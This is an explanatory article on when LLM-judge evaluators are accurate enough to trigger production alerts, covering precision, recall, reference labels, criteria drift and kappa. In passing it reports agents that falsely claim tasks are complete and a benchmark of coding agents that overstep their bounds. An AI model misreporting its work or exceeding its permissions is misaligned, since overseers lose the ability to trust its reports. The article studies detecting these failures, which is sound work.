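# When a Rubric-Based Evaluator Is Accurate Enough for Production Alerts

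## What a rubric-based evaluator does and what an alert asks of it

A rubric-based evaluator is a language model that checks an AI product's outputs against written criteria and returns a verdict on each, usually pass or fail. Companies run these evaluators on live traffic to find bad outputs before customers complain, and some use the verdicts to trigger alerts to staff.

An online shop allows refunds for 30 days after delivery. A customer asks the shop's support assistant whether a kettle that arrived five weeks ago can be returned, and the assistant says yes, because the shop gives refunds for 60 days. The answer reads well but is wrong. After it is sent, the shop's monitoring software gives the evaluator the question, the answer and the policy page on refunds as its input. The evaluator's *rubric*, its written criteria, requires the answer to state the refund period given in the policy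 and to tell the customer how to start a return. The *judge model*, the language model inside the evaluator, checks the answer against each criterion and returns "not met" for the refund period, with a sentence of explanation. A rule then turns the judge model's results into a verdict. In this shop, one unmet criterion fails the whole answer, and that fail verdict is a *flag*. If the flag opens a ticket for a support agent, who can write to the customer before the customer posts the kettle, the shop has an *alert*.

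A change to any of these parts can change the verdict. The rubric alone involves many choices. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes binary criteria (met or unmet) from ordinal ones (a level on a scale) and nominal ones (a category with no order). Criteria can carry weights, and the judge model can be allowed to answer that it cannot assess a criterion. Someone has to decide whether that answer counts as a fail, earns partial credit, scores zero or is left out of the score. For the shop, this decision determines what happens when the policy page fails to load.

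The instructions around the rubric also affect accuracy. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, kept one judge model at the digital bank Nubank and let an optimisation program rewrite its prompt. On a check of card-delivery data, accuracy against the majority vote of three analysts rose from 58% to 73%. At Meta, business agents answer on behalf of many merchants. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, point out that the same statement can be correct for one business and a fabrication for another, so the judge model's verdict depends on the facts it is given.

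The final rule also affects how many outputs are flagged. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs a judge model up to five times on the same output and flags the output only if it fails every run. For three of the company's most critical checks, going from one run to three with the same rubric cut flags on a fixed set of test cases by about 40% on average. *PReMISE* (2026), which presents a method for auditing and repairing rubrics, treats one judge model with two rubrics as two evaluators. Changing any other part also creates a different evaluator, so an accuracy figure applies only to the combination of parts that was tested.

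### Why teams use evaluators

An answer similar to the kettle one led to a legal claim. In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket's date of issue, even if they had already flown. The airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Nearly three months passed before an employee who saw Moffatt's screenshot admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

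Ordinary monitoring provides little evidence in such a case, because a web server returns the same success code whether the refund period is right or wrong. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, counts a success code with the wrong content as an error and warns that checks on response codes will not catch it. The shop could write a test that searches each answer for "30 days", but that test would fail a correct answer that said "a month" and pass an incorrect one that said "the usual 30 days don't apply to you".

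*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes silent failures in one production agent system whose 4,286 tests kept passing through most of the incidents. The best single detector was a person looking at the product as a user would. The paper collects incidents that the tests had missed, so its figures don't measure how often tests miss failures in general, but they show how much can go wrong while every test passes.

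But people cannot read everything. In contact centres, reviewers typically audit less than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026). MagicSchool's evaluators produced 2.5 million verdicts in six months. At one minute each, people would need about 42,000 hours to read that many. Teams cannot rely on customer complaints instead, since Luo and Gao note that explicit feedback can be sparse and can come mostly from a small group of users.

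So teams combine methods. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of survey respondents relied on human checks, 52% on judge models and 42% on coded rules. Every team in its case studies that used a judge model also had people review some of the outputs.

### The four possible outcomes

To find out how often the evaluator is right, somebody has to judge the same outputs. Suppose the shop's staff read 1,000 answers and mark each one as a failure or as acceptable. Their verdicts are the *reference labels*, though people disagree about whose verdicts should serve as the labels. Each answer then falls into one of four cells, depending on the evaluator's verdict and the reference label.

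| | Evaluator flags it | Evaluator passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable answer | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are real failures (100 of 1,000, or 10%). *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the evaluator flags (80 of 100, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes (855 of 900, or 95%). *Precision* is the share of flags that are real failures (80 of 125, or 64%). Precision also depends on the base rate, so it can fall sharply when failures are rare, even if recall and specificity don't change.

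Plain accuracy, 935 right out of 1,000, hides most of this. An evaluator that passed every answer would get 900 right and catch nothing. Gupta and colleagues ran into a real version of the problem with a check on whether the agent verified customer input. Always giving the commoner verdict would have been right 78% of the time, and their first handwritten prompt managed 69%. (The test set was tiny, about 27 samples.)

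In a starker case, Luo and Gao audited a panel of judge models that had been in production for over a year. They measured how well it detected conversations in which the agent could have answered but did not. The share of these failures that the panel flagged, minus the share of other conversations it flagged, was −0.022. The panel was flagging good and bad conversations at about the same rate, although every measurement of its separate components had looked acceptable.

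All of these figures depend on which outcome counts as the "positive". Here a positive is a flagged failure. Several papers count successes instead, which can give very different figures for the same evaluator. Luo and Gao report that, for one agent, the judge models alone had a recall of 53.8% and a precision of 66.7% at recognising *completed* tasks. Those percentages and the reported accuracy of 75.6% fit a sample of 78 conversations, 26 completed and 52 not. On those counts, the same system flagged 45 of the 52 failures, a recall of 87%, and 45 of its 57 flags were right, a precision of 79%.

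### Alerts from one flag, alerts from a rate

Google defines an alert as a notification meant for a human to read, sent as a ticket, an email or a pager message, and says every pager message should call for action. Staff who get too many pager messages start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. An alert sent when nothing is wrong therefore does harm, and how much depends on what triggered it.

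A single flag can raise an alert, as with the kettle. The support agent who gets the ticket acts on that one answer, so the verdict on it has to be right. Precision determines how much of the agent's day goes to false alarms. Before MagicSchool reworked its evaluators, they raised 4,002 flags on a synthetic benchmark, of which 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. Afterwards they raised 88, of which 43 were real, a precision of 49%. Rohlfs and colleagues audited the two batches by somewhat different methods, but no plausible difference in method would explain a gap that large.

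Recall determines how many failures go unreported, and it can be low without any outward sign. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested judge models on "false successes", cases in which an agent says a task is done when it is not. On one benchmark, with the threshold set to flag a tenth of the cases, the strongest judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13% of the false successes. Flagging a tenth at random would catch about 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. However, a small statistical classifier caught 72% at the same flag rate, so the cases did contain detectable signs of failure.

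The other kind of alert, a rate alert, responds to a change across many answers. A judge model scores each interaction, a dashboard tracks the recent average, and the on-call team gets a message when the average falls. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes this as the common setup, and monitoring products such as Langfuse let teams set an alert for when a score drops below a threshold. The team wants to know whether the assistant has got worse, perhaps because of a faulty release or an outdated policy page. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to alerts based on reliability targets, defines precision for such alerts as the share of detected events that were significant. A rate alert can do well on that measure even if many of the judge's flags on individual answers are wrong.

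It can do so because errors in a count partly cancel. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are positive. The classifier misses 170 positives and wrongly includes 170 negatives, so it labels only 77% of items correctly, but its count of 1,000 is exact. The errors cancel exactly only at that base rate. If only 500 of the 1,500 items were positive, the same error rates would give a count of about 755, so the count would fall by about a quarter when the true number had halved.

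A rate alert can work despite wrong verdicts if the evaluator's error rates are steady and known. In the shop, if real failures doubled from 10% to 20% of answers, the flagged share would rise from 12.5% to 20%. It would also rise to about 20% if the assistant did not change but the evaluator's specificity fell from 95% to 87%. In an extreme case at MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate on factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, and it took staff considerable time to establish that the product had not changed.

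Neither kind of alert stops the customer from reading the wrong answer. Software that does this is called a *guardrail*. According to the AI Evals FAQ's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, guardrails typically have a few milliseconds to run and consist of simple rules or light classifiers, and teams treat their false positives as product bugs because users see them. Evaluators usually run after the answer has been sent. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a call to a judge model took about four seconds, which is a long wait to add to every reply.

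The consequences of errors also differ. MagicSchool flags an output only if every run fails it. This keeps the analysts' queue short, but a single lenient run lets a bad output through, and Rohlfs and colleagues say the trade-off would not suit a front-line moderation system. Delay further limits what an alert can prevent. Moffatt booked the outbound flight on the day of the chat and the return flight five days later. Blocking the chatbot's answer could have prevented both purchases, but an alert that staff handled within a few days could at best have prevented the second.

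No single figure can show that an evaluator is accurate enough. The shop also has to say whose reading of the refund policy the reference labels follow, which answers its staff labelled, whether a flag opens a ticket or feeds a weekly rate, and how long the figures hold once the assistant, the policy or the judge model changes.

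## Who decides what counts as a correct output

Suppose the shop's assistant had correctly answered the kettle question by saying that the customer can't have a refund because the 30 days have passed. The answer doesn't explain how to start a return, since the customer can't make one, but it fails the rubric because every answer must include that explanation. One manager at the shop agrees that it should fail, because a faulty kettle could still be returned under the guarantee, while another thinks the answer was fine.

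Their disagreement changes the evaluator's measured accuracy, even though the evaluator itself stays the same. Suppose that 30 of the 100 failures among the shop's 1,000 labelled answers were correct refusals like this one, and that the evaluator flagged 24 of the 30. Precision is still 64% by the strict manager's labels, but it is 45% by the lenient manager's, because only 56 of the 125 flags are then real failures. Labelling more answers will not settle which manager is right.

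The general argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can call an output wrong without a standard for what a right one would be.
2. Every measure of an evaluator's accuracy compares two sets of verdicts on the same outputs and takes one set as given.
3. Such a comparison can show how far the two sets differ, but not that the given set is right.
4. So somebody has to choose the given set on other grounds. In a product, those grounds are the purposes that the output serves, and the choice belongs to the people who have those purposes.

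Checking the labels does not solve this problem. If a director reviews the managers' labels, the director's verdicts become the given set, and the same question arises about them.

A model that tests its own rubric can miss the rubric's mistakes. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a model tested its own rubric for grading security reports on invented cloud systems. The researchers had planted the flaws in those systems, so they had decided in advance which reports were correct. The model wrote 72 test reports and the verdict each should get, and in every round a judge model agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts. Yet the rubric passed only 5.6% of the correct reports because it required them to recommend fixes, which the task hadn't asked for. The model's test reports also included fixes, so the tests couldn't expose the mistake. One revision using 36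 reports labeled pass or fail raised the share of correct reports that passed to between 81% and 83%.

Agreement among several models is weak evidence for the same reason. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judge models score news summaries, found the rubric clauses on which the models disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, reword those clauses. Agreement among the five then rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with expert ratings showed no detectable change.

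The claim about purposes needs its own defence because it doesn't follow from how accuracy is calculated. A refund answer serves the customer, who wants to know whether to post the kettle back, and the shop, which wants customers to get what its policy allows. If someone called the answer wrong for a reason that mattered to neither, they would have to explain why the shop should act on that judgment.

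van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, and one of them, who works on voice interfaces for cars, described what happens when the two standards come apart. In test sessions the assistant would do something only roughly related to the request. The engineers saw a bug, while the person in the test was delighted: "It just did what I wanted." An evaluator built to the engineers' labels would have flagged that output.

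### Some outputs are plainly right or wrong

If the shop's policy page says 30 days, an answer that says 60 is wrong. The shop can change its policy, but it cannot decide that the page says something else. Checking an answer against the page shows only whether the two match, so somebody still has to decide which mismatches count as failures.

If an answer gives a shop's return window as "a month" instead of "30 days", a customer who receives a parcel on 1 January and sends it back on 1 February will be a day late, though most people would pass the answer. Another answer may contain only true statements but leave out that the customer pays the return postage. Whether either answer fails depends on how many annoyed customers the shop will accept for the sake of short, plain answers.

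Who decides what counts as correct can greatly change an evaluator's results, even when the rubric seems to cover only facts. RAGTruth is a public dataset of model-written answers and summaries in which human annotators marked statements that the source text did not support. When Asgari and colleagues asked a judge model for a verdict without a checklist, it passed 81% of the responses that the annotators had judged faithful. With ten general checks for faithfulness, it passed 41% of them but caught 95% of the unfaithful responses, up from 88%.

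One of the ten checks ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and it failed more than half of the faithful answers to questions. The annotators had accepted light inference, because combining several passages into one answer requires it. They had also allowed small errors in side details. After the researchers adjusted the rubric to fit the annotators' labels, a model reviewed it and restored a strict check on copied details, noting that misquoted numbers in minor details "are still unfaithful". That standard is reasonable, and a bank might well want it, but the annotators had used a more lenient one.

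Whether an omission counts as an error depends even more on what someone decides to require. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the security task without a rubric, it had not been told that reports must be complete, and it passed every report that left out a planted finding.

### Users disagree, and some are mistaken

The people whose purposes the output serves can also disagree about what counts as correct. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for AI answers. For a question about breakfast cereal, a dietitian wanted only products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar, while lay users cared more about layout, plain wording and cost. An answer could easily satisfy one group and fail the other, even though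 neither was confused about the facts.

People within a company can also disagree about what counts as a correct output. An interviewee who works on legal document analysis told van der Maden and colleagues that the employer, the vendor, the user and the technical staff each cared about something different. Another interviewee held a meeting to find out what colleagues meant by quality, and learned that designers and product managers meant user experience while the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on "groundedness", meaning that the customer's documents support the answer. Product managers could understand it, and it was the option people were "rejecting the least". This gave the team a shared standard, though not necessarily the one that best fitted the product.

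The same evaluator can seem accurate or inaccurate depending on whose judgments it is compared with. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a study of older models, found that a judge model agreed with lay users 80% of the time on both dietetics and mental health, but with experts significantly less often.

Telling the model in that study to answer as an expert raised its agreement with experts and lowered its agreement with lay users to 76%. In contrast, the newer *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judge models were closer to expert raters than to crowd workers on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. A team that used the crowd's ratings as reference labels would have judged both models less accurate than a team that used the experts' ratings. Nobody can tell in advance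 which group a given model will agree with more, so the team has to choose the group first.

Experts should be able to correct a label if the person who gave it would change it if they knew what the expert knows. A customer who was pleased to hear "60 days" was mistaken about the policy and would withdraw the approval on learning the truth, so an expert who overrules that customer is serving the customer's own purpose. If the person would still disagree, the dispute is about purposes, and whoever is responsible for the product has to settle it. One team in the interviews had built a training chatbot that sounded fine to them, until a younger Black woman told them it was patronising. No specialist could have shown that she was wrong about how it sounded to her, and the team accepted that they had to act.

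That person's authority has limits. Air Canada could not decide for itself that its chatbot's answer was acceptable, because a tribunal made the final decision. Laws, and harm to people outside the conversation, limit any standard a company and its customers might agree on.

When labellers disagree, teams usually settle the dispute by vote. Google's guide for web developers, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, warns that an evaluator built on one expert's labels inherits that expert's biases. Two experts can reveal a disagreement but not break a tie, while an odd number of three or more can decide by majority. The guide also tells teams to stop and repair the rubric when a second expert disagrees with the first. This is often better than voting, because a vote on one answer doesn't settle how to label similar ones. A majority label also hides the fact that some outputs have more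 than one defensible verdict.

Voting on the criteria avoids part of the problem. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted to keep or delete each proposed criterion and suggested changes to its wording. A criterion needed two votes to be kept. In *APTER* (2026), a method for training models with expert rubrics, experts review each case where they and the judge model disagree and decide whether the fault lies in the output, the judge model's decision, the rubric for that question, or the general criteria behind it. For the shop, this review would distinguish cases where the judge model misread "30 days" from cases where the criterion should never have applied to refusals.

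Letting a model choose the criteria is cheaper but risky. On 100 examples from *RubricBench* (2026), in which the evaluator picks the better of two answers, a Gemini model chose correctly 83% of the time with human-written rubrics and 54% with model-written ones. Guessing would get about 50%. Human evaluators also did worse with the model-written rubrics, so the main problem was the criteria.

### How an evaluator can still be wrong

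Even when users set the standard, an evaluator can be wrong, including when some users agree with its verdict. Once the shop has decided that an answer must give the refund period in the policy, an evaluator or a member of staff who passes "60 days" when the policy gives a different period has made a mistake.

Evaluators do make such mistakes, sometimes on a large scale. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations, kept the answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that applied the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict flipped in only 17% of the pairs with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA, two families of open-weight models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some of the failures may come from poor reversals. Stronger models can follow a fixed standard much more closely.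 Using six checks that a researcher had written for each cloud system, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 96% of the correct security reports and caught every flawed one.

This reply works only if the shop fixes the standard before it compares verdicts. If the managers can rewrite a criterion whenever they dislike a result, they can make any evaluator look accurate. But people often do not know what their standard is until they have read some outputs.

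### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this problem in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automated checks. A model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the versions that best match those marks.

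The researchers used Twitter to recruit nine industry practitioners with experience building products on language models. Participants checked the output of a model that had to extract up to three well-known entities, excluding hashtags, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. They could change the task, and one did. Each had up to 40 minutes with the tool and thought aloud while using it. Six began by letting the model suggest criteria, one began by writing a criterion, and two began by grading outputs. One participant who had skipped the grading said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

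Participants' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. Some people added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen. Others reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns.

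The hashtag rule was harder to apply. Some outputs kept the tag "#Nike", while others dropped the symbol and listed "Nike". One participant who noticed this became unsure what the rule should be and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others interpreted the rule differently. One did not want Nike extracted at all if it came from a hashtag, and the other wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same code, which checked for the "#" character. This matched only the second person's grades, and even a better model could not have satisfied both people with one check.

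At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the checks matched their grades. The nine ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5, with four above the midpoint and four below it. Participants with low confidence were mainly still unsure of their own criteria. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite no longer believing it was bad.

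The tool's measured performance is out of date, since it used GPT-4 to write checks and GPT-3.5 to produce the outputs. In a separate test on product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. A fully automatic method caught 49% at the same rate of wrong failures. The finding about people does not depend on those models, but it comes from nine developers, most of them working on somebody else's task for less than an hour. They had no customers to answer to, and a person with a real use for the extracted names might have known from the start whether Nike belonged on the list. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adjusting them to what the model produced, but their study was too short to test this.

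Later work also found that people discover criteria by reading. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores on tasks such as screening CVs and sorting patients by urgency. All 12 had experience with evaluators, but they still discovered criteria as they went, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The two studies share several authors and a similar design, so this is closer to a repetition than an independent test.

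In a more independent check, Szymanski and colleagues had participants write criteria after seeing only the question, then revise them after reading three answers. Some additions were clear improvements, as when a dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them. Others only described the answer. When one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should say so right away. The criteria of experts, lay users and models all moved towards features of the answers they had been shown. The researchers ask whether this shift reflects a better understanding of the standard or a kind of overfitting, in which people come to want whatever the model tends to do. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and, if the budget allows, review outputs afterwards. They did not test whether this order makes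 the evaluator more accurate.

Some apparent drift is also just inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart, without telling them it would be repeated. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings, where 1 means perfect repeatability, was 0.59. The average rating rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and the importance people gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not detectably change. Despite the paper's title, these results look more like people applying a stable standard inconsistently than changing their standard. Research ideas are much harder to judge than refund answers.

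In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automated evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher. But each person also rated one unchanged idea in both rounds, and those ratings rose too. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, no gain remained. Without this correction, the tuning would have looked like a success, though the correction is rough because it relies on only one idea per person.

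### Versions, labels and relabelling

A shop cannot wait for its criteria to stop changing before it measures anything. It can, however, record which standard each measurement used.

Deciding what counts as a correct output starts with naming one person who has the last word. At the kettle shop, that might be the head of customer service, who is already responsible for the refund policy. For Meta's business agents, each merchant would have to decide what is true of its own shop. Without such a person, a score has no consequences. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had asked whether the company would withdraw a product over bad scores, and nobody had answered.

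The decider then signs off a dated, numbered version of the rubric. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed template for documenting judge models, covers the goal of the evaluation, the definition of each criterion and, for new criteria, how the team validated them. It helps to add a short reason for each decision, such as "correct refusals need not explain returns, because customers found it confusing". Only six of the 19 interviewees described keeping such records, so the practice seems uncommon. It also helps to note who or what proposed each criterion. Asgari and colleagues advise teams to protect criteria that came from people or their labels from automatic rewriting, since a model's edits can change how the evaluator behaves.

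Software can help with a rubric's wording. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a user's rubric against a second rubric that defines a good one. Such a check can find a vague criterion, but it can't determine whether the shop's customers care about that criterion.

Labels should record a verdict on each criterion as well as on the whole answer. Several EvalGen participants asked for this, and three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single grade. Labelling each criterion takes longer and isn't always necessary, since the security rubric improved with only one pass or fail label per report. Separate labels become valuable when a criterion changes.

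Suppose the head of customer service sides with the lenient manager, and version 2 of the rubric requires return instructions only when the item can be returned. This loosens the criterion, so staff need to reread only the answers that had failed it (if the shop had tightened it, they would have to reread the ones that had passed). If they had recorded only one label per answer, they could not tell which failures to reread. Precision against the new labels is 45% until the shop also puts version 2 into the evaluator. If the evaluator then stops flagging the 24 correct refusals and nothing else changes, the flagged share falls from 12.5% to 10.1%. A manager watching the dashboard could mistake that drop for an improvement in the assistant unless the chart marks the date of the new version.

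Chrome for Developers suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the outputs after a week, without seeing the first labels, to check whether their labeling has changed while the rubric has not. If the two sets of labels differ, either the criterion is loosely worded or the expert is inconsistent. New labels from the same person will not help much until somebody finds out which it is.

The standard can also change without anybody rereading an output. *PromptOps* (2026) lists changes in a company's policies among the reasons a fixed judge model can stop matching what people want. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days in June, the evaluator needs the new policy page from the day of the change. But the old kettle answer should keep its label, because the assistant promised 60 days when the shop gave 30, and the shop would have sent the kettle back to a customer who relied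 on that promise.

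## Measuring agreement between an evaluator and human raters

Once the shop has settled on a version of its rubric and used it to label some answers, it can check how closely the evaluator matches those labels. The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of answers on which the evaluator and the human raters give the same verdict. For pass or fail verdicts, this is the same as accuracy.

Suppose staff label 1,000 answers and find 20 failures. Evaluator A flags none of the answers. Evaluator B flags 30, 15 of them real failures and 15 acceptable. A is wrong about the 20 failures, and B is wrong about the 5 failures it misses and the 15 acceptable answers it flags. Both therefore agree with staff on 98% of the answers, although A is useless because it catches no failures.

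### Measures that tell the two apart

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds the level that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the evaluator and the staff each assigned the same share of fail verdicts as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

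Staff fail 2% of the answers and pass 98%. Evaluator A passes everything, so its chance agreement is 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. Its observed agreement is also 0.98, so its kappa is 0. Evaluator B fails 3% and passes 97%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.02 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9512. Its kappa is (0.98 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512), or about 0.59.

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which makes little sense for graded scores. If a rubric has the grades 0, 1 and 2 and a person gives a 2, a judge model that gives a 1 is closer than one that gives a 0. *Weighted kappa* counts larger disagreements more heavily. With linear weights, a one-grade miss on this scale counts half as much as a two-grade miss, and with quadratic weights it counts a quarter as much.

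*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with categories or grades, and with missing labels, so it can measure how well the shop's staff agree with one another even when each has labelled only some of the answers. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among agreement measures, recommends also reporting confidence intervals and examining the pattern of disagreements.

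*Macro F1* comes from machine learning. The F1 score for one verdict is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all possible verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. *Balanced accuracy* similarly averages recall and specificity. It carries the same information as *Youden's J*, which is recall plus specificity minus 1.

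| Measure | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87% |

These figures are the same whether success or failure counts as the positive class, so readers can take them from papers that use either convention.

### Kappa depends on the base rate

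Kappa reveals evaluator A's weakness, but it is a poor way to compare results from different products. Even if evaluator B catches 75% of failures and passes about 98.5% of good answers on every product, its kappa changes with how common failures are.

| Base rate | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.4% | 0.31 |
| 2% | 98.0% | 0.59 |
| 10% | 96.1% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 93.8% | 0.79 |
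| 50% | 86.7% | 0.73 |

The evaluator is the same in every row. A team that labelled a sample with many failures would report a kappa of almost 0.8, and could then measure 0.3 on live traffic even though the evaluator was just as accurate.

Statisticians call low kappa values at extreme base rates the kappa paradox or prevalence paradox, and it turns up often in work on judge models. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds. The paper attributes the low values largely to the paradox, but that can't be the full explanation, because with two possible verdicts a low base rate can shrink kappa towards zero but can't make it negative. Kappa is negative only when the judge flags real violations at a lower rate than it flags clean runs.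 With so few violations this may be chance, but the two figures give no evidence that the judge could detect them.

Something similar can happen with graded scores. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for the form of summaries, although the two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one grade. These figures are consistent with 28 summaries, of which 22 got the same high grade in both sets and six got one grade lower in just one set, so that no summary got the lower grade in both.

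Researchers disagree about what to use instead. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) prefers Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. But in the example above, AC1 is 0.98 for both evaluators, so it doesn't show the difference the shop needs to see. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for balanced accuracy or Youden's J, on the grounds that a team choosing a judge wants accuracy against the truth, and correcting for chance is unnecessary when the truth is known. Human labels are not quite the truth, but the practical argument is sound, because J stays at 0.73 in every row of the table. However, neither measure shows how many flags are false alarms. Half of evaluator B's flags are wrong, even though its balanced accuracy is 87%.

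It is safest to publish the four counts, because anyone can calculate all of these measures from them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) provides some of this information by reporting raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, which helps readers tell whether a low kappa or alpha comes from an erratic judge or from imbalanced labels.

### Why "substantial agreement" is not a pass mark

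In 1977 Richard Landis and Gary Koch labeled ranges of kappa: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They called the divisions arbitrary. Papers on judge models still use the labels to judge quality, and some turn them into a threshold. *Listening to the Workforce* (2026), a study of construction workers' posts, required a kappa of at least 0.70 and cited Landis and Koch among its sources, although their scale has no boundary at 0.70.

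By this scale, evaluator B is "fair", "moderate" or "substantial" depending on how many failures are in the sample. Two evaluators with the same kappa can also behave quite differently. Suppose evaluator C catches only 9 of the 20 failures and wrongly flags one good answer. Its kappa is 0.59, the same as B's. B would send staff 30 alerts, half of them false, and miss 5 failures, while C would send 10 alerts, one of them false, and miss 11. A shop that can correct a wrong refund promise with one email might well prefer B, while a team that gets woken at night by alerts might prefer C. Kappa can't be used to choose between them because it doesn't account for how much harm a miss or a false alarm does.

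### How well recent evaluators agree with people

Results on this question age quickly, so each one belongs to the judge models that produced it.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on long research reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 questions, and three commercial research agents answered each question, producing 303 reports. Nine human annotators supplied the reference grades. With three grades (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a macro F1 of 0.53 to 0.57. Counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" raised the scores to between 0.72 and 0.76.

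Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones. Moving from three grades to two raises agreement partly because there are fewer grades to choose from. If all grades are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two, so the change alone would account for a rise of roughly 0.17. Some improvement remains after allowing for this. A team that only needs to know whether to raise an alert loses little by using two grades, provided it decides which of them "partially" counts as.

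Including short examples in each criterion raised the two-grade score by one to three points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to what guessing would score.

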